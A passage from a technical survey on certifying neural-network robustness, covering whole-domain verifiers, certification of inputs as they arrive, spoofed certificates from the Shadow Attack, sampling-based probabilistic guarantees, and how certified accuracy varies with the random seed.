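The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the box in which the intruder is distant and much slower, about 0.02% of the full input range. They may also be vacuous, since the property holds automatically if no input in the box reaches the required confidence. TwoSafe checks for confident inputs only at the centres of the regions it analyses, and it found some for every network except the ACAS Xu one.

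Instead of choosing the threshold in advance, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, compute the "minimal globally robust bound", which is in effect the lowest threshold at which a guarantee of this kind holds. Their verifier tightens a lower and an upper bound on this threshold and can stop at any time. After three hours, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier, and the new one was about 130 times as fast. Because a gap remained, three hours were not always enough to find the exact threshold.

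### Where the exponential count returns

When its bounds are too loose, TwoSafe cuts the problem in two and tries again. It can halve the range of the shared number a for some coordinate, which divides the input domain, or the range of b or c. When it halves the range of a, one half covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the other covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. Because these intervals overlap, the verifier still checks pairs such as 0.46 and 0.54, which it would miss if both inputs had to be on the same side of 0.5.

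On ACAS Xu, the symmetric proofs took 2,838 cuts at κ = 0.99 and 168,798 at κ = 0.6. Covering the same small box with cubes of radius 0.001 would take 6.25 billion cubes. TwoSafe makes far fewer cuts than that because it cuts only where a proof fails. In the worst case, though, the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If the activity-recognition proof had needed one cut in each of its 561 coordinates, it would have produced about 10^169 pieces.

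SABRE, a verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, compares the value a unit receives in one copy of the network with the value the same unit receives in the other. It treats positive and negative differences as separate cases instead of dividing the input space. In a small example, splitting on one unit's own sign bounded the difference between the two outputs between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of the difference at that unit raised the lower bound to −0.067. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units rather than the number of inputs. SABRE is also incomplete, because the sign of a difference does not determine which units are active.

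The property also differs, because SABRE tries to prove that one chosen output changes by at most a tolerance δ when the input changes by at most r, whatever the network's confidence. The table shows how many problems the verifier settled, including the easy ones that needed no splitting. The time limits ranged from 7 minutes to 2 hours. GTSRB is a collection of traffic sign images.

| Network | Units | Problems | Settled without splitting | Settled with splitting | Total |
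|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 109 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 85 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 42 |

The four image networks are larger than any in TwoSafe's tests, but Fukuda and colleagues let x and x′ vary only within an L-infinity ball of radius at most 12/256 around one given image. Extending the property to every MNIST-sized image this way would take at least 11^784, or about 10^816, such balls. The balls would also have to overlap so that every close pair lay inside at least one of them.

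Even inside these small balls, the number of inputs that can vary matters. In a separate test on 45 problems, SABRE settled 41 when an eighth of the inputs could vary and 24 when all of them could. The average number of units that could switch rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068. Each additional free input can therefore add work indirectly for a method that splits on units, by letting more units switch.

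### Certification on arrival

A deployed system never receives most of its possible inputs. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces about 315 million in a year, far fewer than the 10^548 balls needed to cover the MNIST box. It may therefore be enough to certify each picture when it arrives and decline to answer if the certificate fails.

A Lipschitz constant L for the difference between any two scores makes this almost free, since it turns the margin into a certified radius. For each arriving input, the system

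1. runs the network once,
2. computes the margin, and
3. returns the best label if the margin is greater than Lr, or abstains otherwise.

The globally robust networks of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson abstain in this way. Leino (2023) points out in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that such certificates require no extra computation at run time, because the Lipschitz constant does not change after training.

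The guarantee covers the whole domain before the first input arrives. Whenever the system answers, the network gives the same label to every input within distance r, so two inputs that receive different answers are more than 2r apart. No cover is needed because L limits how fast the scores can change anywhere in the box. The connectedness argument still applies, but the system abstains on inputs near the decision boundary.

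The guarantee does not cover how often the system will answer. An attacker can also force it to abstain when an image's margin is only just above Lr, because a tiny change can then push the margin below Lr. The attacker cannot obtain a different label this way. Only a margin above 2Lr rules out forced abstention for changes of up to r, because every input within r then still has a margin above Lr.

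Whether refusals are acceptable depends on the application. A photo-sorting service can send the doubtful images to a person. But a collision-avoidance system has to give an advisory every second, so it would need a second controller, with its own safety case, for the inputs on which the network abstains.

### How often such a system answers

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the system returns the correct label rather than abstaining. For CIFAR-10, Leino put the best networks with deterministic L2 certificates at about 60% in early 2023, when ordinary networks exceeded 95%. The best network in Prach and Lampert's later comparison reached 78.1% at a small L2 radius of 36/255, so it would still fail to give a certified correct answer for more than one test image in five.

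Some of those refusals are unnecessary, because the margin test uses one constant, L, for the whole domain, and a score near a particular input may change much more slowly than L allows. Leino proves that for any decision boundary that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce, some choice of scores gives the same labels and makes the test exact with a single constant.

For example, suppose there are two labels, and the margin at each input is its distance to the decision boundary. Moving an input changes its margin by at most the distance moved, so L is 1. The test then accepts an input exactly when the boundary is more than r away.

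ReLU networks cannot represent such scores exactly, because they are piecewise linear, while the inputs at a fixed L2 distance from a corner form a curved surface. Suppose a network takes two numbers and gives one label when both are negative and another when either is positive, with a margin equal to the absolute value of the larger number. L is 1, and the boundary has a corner at (0, 0). The input (0.8r, 0.8r) is 1.13r from the boundary, which is far enough, but its margin is only 0.8r, so the system abstains.

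The effect grows with dimension. At the same kind of corner in d dimensions, an input can be almost r√d from the boundary and still fail the test. For 784 pixels, that distance is almost 28r. The test rejects every input in the cube of side r that touches the corner from outside, but the share of that cube within r of the corner falls from 79% in two dimensions to 0.25% in ten.

More units can round off the scores near a corner. In an experiment with two inputs, Leino used data that a network with two hidden units could separate robustly. A network with 20 hidden units still could not certify all the data, and certifying nearly all of it took 200. It is unclear how this extends to photographs, because training may also avoid sharp corners or round only those near the training images. Leino suggests using smooth units in place of ReLUs.

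Randomized smoothing already produces smooth scores, and Leino reports that it achieves clearly higher certified accuracy than the deterministic methods. It can also certify inputs as they arrive, but each input takes many runs of the network instead of one.

### Spoofed certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. Their Shadow Attack makes changes that are large in L2 or L-infinity distance but hard for a person to notice. Most attacks limit the distance between the original and the altered image, but this one penalises changes that are rough, shift the average colour or affect red, green and blue differently, so the result looks like a soft change in lighting.

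Against randomized smoothing, the attack alters an image so that the network gives the same wrong label to as many noisy copies of it as possible. The smoothed classifier then returns that label with a large certified radius. In one example, it labeled an altered image of a black swan "hook".

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded for every test image on which the classifier had not abstained. A restricted version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded for 98.5%. The table compares the average certified L2 radii of unaltered and altered images. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise the classifier adds.

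| Images | Noise level | Radius, unaltered | Radius, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The wrong labels had larger certificates on average at every noise level for CIFAR-10, but not at the two higher levels for ImageNet. For ImageNet, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels because trying all 999 would have taken too long, so the figures may understate what an attacker could achieve.

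They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks with deterministic L-infinity certificates. At a radius of 8/255, the smaller networks certified a correct label for an average of 28% of unaltered images and a wrong label for 33% of altered ones. The result at 2/255 is less clear because the paper's text puts the attack's success rate at roughly 15%, while its table implies about half.

### What the certificates still guarantee

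Ghiasi and colleagues accept that the spoofed certificates are mathematically correct. The label is constant around the altered image, but the certificate does not guarantee that the label is right. This attack is the reverse of the blind-spot attack, in which the network usually classified the altered image correctly but was not robust around it.

The altered image must also lie well outside the original's certified ball. Two certified balls with different labels cannot share an input, so the distance between their centres must be greater than the sum of their radii. With the average CIFAR-10 radii at noise level 0.5, that sum is 1.12. Changing each of a photograph's 3,072 values by just over 5 of 256 possible levels is enough to exceed it.

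Defenders of certification can therefore reply that the attacker exceeded the allowed change. If the attacker can change an image by at most r, a certificate of radius r on arrival proves that the network would have given the unaltered image the same label, so the attacker did not cause any error. This guarantee is useful when something outside the classifier limits the change, such as a known bound on sensor noise. It is much less useful against someone who can submit any picture that looks normal, because a picture can still look normal to a person when the L2 change is larger than r.

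The operator also can't tell which case applies. A researcher running an experiment has the original image and can measure how far the altered one has moved from it, but the operator receives only the altered image and a valid certificate. Requiring a larger radius would not reliably help. On CIFAR-10, the spoofed certificates had larger radii on average than the honest ones, so a stricter limit could reject more honest images than spoofed ones.

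A defender could certify against a wider set of changes, including smooth changes in lighting. That would address this attack, but another attacker could use a change outside the new set. The whole-domain proofs have the same limit. TwoSafe can prove that no two confident inputs within r of each other get different labels, but a spoofed image can still receive a confident wrong label if it is further than r from every confident input with the right label.

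## Guarantees from random samples

A sampling guarantee bounds, with a stated confidence, the probability that a random input fails a local check, such as certification at radius r. This is weaker than a cover or a whole-domain proof because it allows some inputs to fail, but the number of samples needed does not depend on d.

### Ten thousand certified inputs

Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 inputs independently from the distribution on which the network will be used, and a verifier certifies the ball of radius r around every one. Let p be the unknown probability that the verifier would not certify the ball around a new input from the same distribution. The probability that all 10,000 inputs pass is (1 − p)^10,000, which is just under 5% for p = 0.0003. The engineer can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.0003.

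More generally, n passes without a failure rule out a failure probability of ε or more, at confidence 1 − δ, once

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

The bound doesn't depend on the input's dimension because each sampled input counts only as a pass or a fail. Ten thousand photographs with 3,072 values each give the same bound as 10,000 five-number inputs to an aircraft network if the same number pass. ε-ProVe relies on the same kind of count, using inputs drawn uniformly from each of its boxes.

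If some inputs fail, the binomial distribution still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. One failure in 10,000 raises the bound from 0.0003 to 0.00047, and ten failures raise it to 0.0017. The CIFAR-10 network had 3,549 test images out of 10,000 that were both certified and correct, so its certified accuracy on new images from the same source is at least 34.7%, again at 95% confidence. A large test set therefore gives a good estimate of certified accuracy for the source it came from.

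The distribution a sample comes from can be narrower than it sounds. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) treat the MNIST test set as a sample from a distribution of handwritten digits, but add that an unbiased reading would limit that distribution to digits written by American employees and high school students. The bound therefore does not extend to other writers.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares the simple count with two more elaborate methods: scenario optimisation, which looks for a solution that satisfies a requirement at sampled points, and conformal prediction, which sets a threshold using a calibration sample. All three assume independent data from one distribution.

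*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses scenario optimisation to avoid tiling the state space of a controller. The number of sampled states does not depend on the number of state variables, but the requirements may fail in a small region. The paper's bound on the probability of reaching the target safely holds only if the requirements are met there too. A system that runs for many steps may pass through such a region even if a random state would rarely fall in it.

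### All radii and confidence levels at once

The simple count works for a radius chosen in advance. A designer who tries a hundred radii on one sample and reports the most favourable result has a hundred chances to be misled. Blohm and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every radius and every confidence threshold at the same time.

Their method needs a local robustness oracle, a program that takes an input and returns its distance to the nearest input with a different label. It then replaces each input x with two numbers:

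q(x) = (robustness of x, confidence at x).

Each input can be plotted as a point, with its confidence on the horizontal axis and its robustness on the vertical axis. An input violates confidence-based global robustness, for a radius r and a threshold κ, if its robustness is below r and its confidence is at least κ. Violations therefore lie in the quadrant to the lower right of the point (κ, r). Changing r or κ only moves the corner of this quadrant.

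The sample size depends on the VC dimension of this family of quadrants, which is a measure of how complicated the family is. A family of sets shatters a group of points if, for every subset of the group, some set in the family contains that subset and no other point of the group. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the family shatters.

Quadrants can shatter two points. Let A have robustness 0.3 and confidence 0.9, and let B have robustness 0.1 and confidence 0.7. The quadrant with r = 0.4 and κ = 0.8 contains only A, and the one with r = 0.2 and κ = 0.6 contains only B. The quadrant with r = 0.4 and κ = 0.6 contains both, and any quadrant with r = 0.05 contains neither.

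Quadrants cannot shatter any set of three points. Any quadrant that contains the least confident point and the most robust point also contains the rest of the set, so at least one point can never be left out on its own. The VC dimension is therefore 2, whether an input has five values or 150,528.

### Deriving the sample size

The sample should contain at least one point from every quadrant whose probability is ε or more, so that any quadrant without a sampled point has probability below ε. The proof uses a hypothetical second sample, also of size n, to find how large n must be.

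1. Suppose the first sample misses a quadrant with probability at least ε. The second sample then contains at least εn/2 points from that quadrant with probability at least 1 − e^(−εn/8).
2. Pool the two samples and divide the 2n points at random into two halves. The probability that at least εn/2 points from the quadrant all land in the second half is at most 2^(−εn/2).
3. There are infinitely many quadrants, but because their VC dimension is 2, they can pick out at most (2n)² different subsets of the 2n points.

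Together, these steps bound the probability that the first sample misses any such quadrant by

(2n)² × 2^(−εn/2) / (1 − e^(−εn/8)).

For their strictest setting, Blohm and colleagues chose ε = 0.0001 and allowed this probability to be 0.005, which gives n = 989,534. There are then at most about 3.9 trillion subsets to consider, and the chance of missing each is about 1.3 × 10^−15. If one radius and one threshold were chosen in advance, about 53,000 inputs would be enough, so being free to choose them afterwards requires about 19 times as many inputs.

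An operator who acts only on confident answers needs a bound for those answers alone. If at least a share p_min of all inputs reaches confidence κ, and the sample contains no violation, then

Pr(robustness < r, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε/p_min.

With p_min = 0.01, the bound is 0.01, so fewer than 1% of the confident inputs have a robustness below r. The sample must also contain enough confident inputs to establish that their overall share is at least p_min. Blohm and colleagues allow another 0.005 probability of error for this step, which brings the total to δ = 0.01. In a sample of 989,534 inputs, the step succeeds for confidence levels that at least about 13,100 of them reach. For higher confidence levels, the theorem gives no bound for confident inputs.

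The method can also look up a radius for a new image. For each confidence level, it records the smallest robustness among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. The graph of these values is a staircase, and the probability that a new input lies below it is less than ε times the number of steps. For 46 steps and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.46%.

### Two meanings of ε-net

Blohm and colleagues call their sample an ε-net, meaning that it contains at least one point from every set of probability at least ε in a chosen family. The term has another meaning in geometry and control theory. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses it for a set of points such that every point of a region is within ε of the set.

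The points of a metric net of this kind are the centres of the balls in a cover. The control paper builds its net from a grid. For the MNIST box and an L2 distance of 1, the grid has 14^784 points, or about 10^899.

Almost all of that box is far from any of the 989,534 sampled inputs. The inputs that correspond to a quadrant in the plane can be scattered anywhere in the box. If the sample contains none of them, they are rare under the sampled distribution, but some may still lie right next to a sampled image.

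Probability nets need not be exponentially large, even in pixel space. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of twice the number of input dimensions, or 1,568 for MNIST. By the same formula, about 970 million random inputs would hit every such box that contains at least 0.0001 of the probability. They could still miss any region where inputs rarely fall, however wide it is.

### The experiments

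Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half with ordinary training and half with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They ran 230 trials, each of which built a staircase from random inputs and compared it with 10,000 unseen test images.

The trials used two oracles, PGD and auto_LiRPA. PGD is an attack that alters an image in many small steps until the network's label for it changes. auto_LiRPA is an incomplete verifier that bounds the network's scores, and a search over radii turns these bounds into a certified distance.

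| | PGD | auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 9.5 million parameters | 1.7 million parameters |
| ε | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| p_min | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Inputs per trial | 989,534 | 31,635 |
| Bound for confident inputs | 1% | 5% |
| Trials consistent with the guarantee | 133 of 150 | 78 of 80 |

With auto_LiRPA on a single desktop computer, a trial took about 8 minutes for a network with 39,000 parameters and about four hours for the largest network. At the largest network's rate, checking 989,534 inputs would take a little over five days, so a stricter guarantee with real certificates is feasible for a network of that size.

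Overall, 19 of the 230 trials were inconsistent with the guarantee, whereas with δ = 0.01 we would expect only two or three failures. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the 19 failures to particular validation sets, which may differ from the test data. Setting those cases aside, they count 5 failures in 180 trials, or 2.8%. Removing failures after seeing where they occur favours the method, so the full count is the fairer summary.

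However, the comparison can also show violations where there are none. At the highest confidence level covered by the theorem, a test set of 10,000 images may contain only about 130 that are confident enough, so two fragile images would exceed the 1% limit. The two exceptions with auto_LiRPA may also be false alarms. In the worst run for that network, 44 test images fell below a staircase of three or four steps. The paper allows 10 images per step, but its own formula gives 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25 per step, so 44 would be within the limit.

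The theorem is proved, so these results test only whether the sampled inputs resemble the test images closely enough for it to be useful. On these two datasets, the sampled inputs mostly did.

### An attack in place of a proof

PGD gives the distance to an adversarial example it has found, but a closer one may exist, so this distance is only an upper bound on robustness. A verifier gives a lower bound. The theorem applies to whatever number the oracle returns. For the network with 9.5 million parameters, it therefore limits only how many confident inputs have an adversarial example within r that PGD finds, not how many have one that PGD misses.

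Attacks and certificates likewise give upper and lower bounds on the truly robust share of a test set. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, if an attack succeeds on a share E of the inputs, at most 1 − E can be robust. Mu and Lim observe that a substantial gap often remains between this limit and the certified share. They also warn against ranking networks by how well they withstand an attack, because adversarial training may have prepared some of them for that attack.

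High dimension doesn't affect the number of local checks, but it can still make each one difficult. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that we can estimate a classifier's ordinary error to within ε by running it on the order of 1/ε² random inputs. The paper proves that, in some cases, a method that can only ask for labels cannot certify robust error. A harmful region inside a ball can be too small for such a method to find, like the hidden spike in the lower bound for black-box search.

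Testing random changes takes less computation than certification, but it measures how often those changes cause errors, whereas a certificate excludes every harmful change within r. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws inputs from a generator program and changes each one at random many times. It measures the risk carefully for some inputs, then fits a linear model that predicts the risk for the rest from their margins. The generator can supply as many independent inputs as the theorem requires, but the guarantee then applies only to inputs drawn from the generator.

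### Noisy copies of old images

Because 989,534 new photographs were not available for these trials, Blohm and colleagues picked images at random from the held-out fifth of the training set and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 to every value. For CIFAR-10, this means an average of about 99 noisy copies of each of 10,000 photographs.

The copies contain much less information than new photographs would. The noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 1.7, while a typical new photograph is, by Prach and Lampert's estimates, about 9 away from its nearest neighbour in the training set. If we count only the 10,000 originals as independent, the formula gives ε = 0.0072 instead of 0.0001. With p_min = 0.01, the bound for confident inputs rises from 1% to 72%. The originals can still support a useful bound for more common predictions, such as 1.8% for a confidence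 level that 40% of inputs reach.

The paper includes a theorem for samples from the wrong distribution. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the real one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. The bound for confident inputs then becomes

(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

The real distribution may put up to Λ more probability on the violations, which increases the numerator, and up to Λ less on confident inputs, which decreases the denominator. The table shows the effect for ε = 0.0001.

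| Λ | Bound for p_min = 0.01 | Bound for p_min = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | No information | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | No information | 0.14 |

With p_min = 0.01, as in the experiments, a shift of 0.001 makes the bound twelve times as large. A shift of 0.005 raises it to 1.02, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. A guarantee for more common predictions tolerates much larger shifts.

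For noisy copies, Λ is 1 when measured in pixel space. Every value in a stored photograph is a multiple of 1/255, and Gaussian noise almost never produces such values, so the set of all stored photographs has probability 1 under the distribution of real photographs and 0 under that of noisy copies. The proof requires only the distance between the two resulting distributions of robustness and confidence, which may be far smaller. But the experiments do not bound that distance, so the formal guarantee covers noisy validation images, and extending it to real photographs depends on the comparison with the test set.

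Ordinary changes in conditions can also be large shifts. For example, a sample of digits with normal contrast does not bound the failure rate on the greyer digits used in the blind-spot attack.

### When someone chooses the input

A sampling guarantee can hold against an attacker who changes an input, as long as the attacker did not choose the original. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, which replaces the computationally demanding certificate of randomized smoothing with a test that needs little computation, and uses a calibration sample to set the test's strictness. On average, at most a share α of future inputs should then pass the test even though an attacker has changed their labels.

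The attacker may know the network's weights and pick the worst change within the ball, but the unaltered input must come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. On ImageNet, with an L2 radius of 0.14 and α = 5%, the low-compute test passed 56% of the images and needed one run of the network for the certification step. The full certificate passed 70% but needed 1,950 runs.

Here α limits wrong approvals as a share of all inputs, not just those that pass the test. If α is 5% and 56% of inputs pass, up to about 9% of the approvals could be wrong without violating the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not hold separately for any particular input, class or subgroup. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if they were equally common, the test could wrongly approve every image in 50 of them and still meet the 5% limit.

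The simple bound of 0.0003 has the same weakness. If one photograph in 3,300 is fragile, an attacker with a copy of the network and a large photo collection can test the photographs in private and submit a fragile one. The attacker then succeeds every time, even though a random photograph still fails with probability 0.0003.

Even without an attacker, a small probability can mean many failures. At a failure rate of 0.0003, a camera that takes 315 million pictures a year could produce about 94,500 that fail the check. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number is at most one a year, the engineer would need to sample about 945 million independent inputs, and all of them would have to be certified.

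### Which network the certified share describes

A certified share describes one trained network. In Le and Cao's MNIST experiment, changing only the random seed gave certified shares with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points and a gap of up to 83 points between two networks. All ten networks were tested on the same 100 images, so the choice of images cannot explain this variation. Randomly sampling 100 images would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points.

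In a repeat of the experiment, the networks had to sort pictures of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five radii and 11.8 points at the largest radius, 0.0009. Accuracy varied by only 0.2 points.

Le and Cao also looked at eleven papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement in each ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. An improvement of that size could come from a lucky seed if each method was trained only once. The comparison is inexact because Le and Cao used ordinary training and picked radii at which the certified share was falling steeply. Networks trained for certification may vary less.

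Le and Cao tested whether random seeds that give a high certified share on some images also do so on others. They split each set of 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 96.6% for MNIST but fell to 31.1% for the Mars pictures. They conclude that a network with an unusually high certified share may lose its advantage on other data. For the Mars pictures, however, sampling noise could explain much of the low correlation. With 50 images in each half, chance alone can shift a result by about 7 points, which is more than the networks differed from one another at that radius.

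An engineer could train ten networks and deploy the one with the highest certified share. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation. The objection is sound if the same images are used both to choose the network and to report its score. To fix this, the engineer can test the chosen network on new images or allow each of the ten networks' bounds only a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The second option keeps the total chance of error within 5% and raises the bound for 10,000 passes without a failure from 0.0003 to 0.00053. Either way, the bound is valid for the chosen network, but the engineer has to test again after retraining it, even if only the seed changes.
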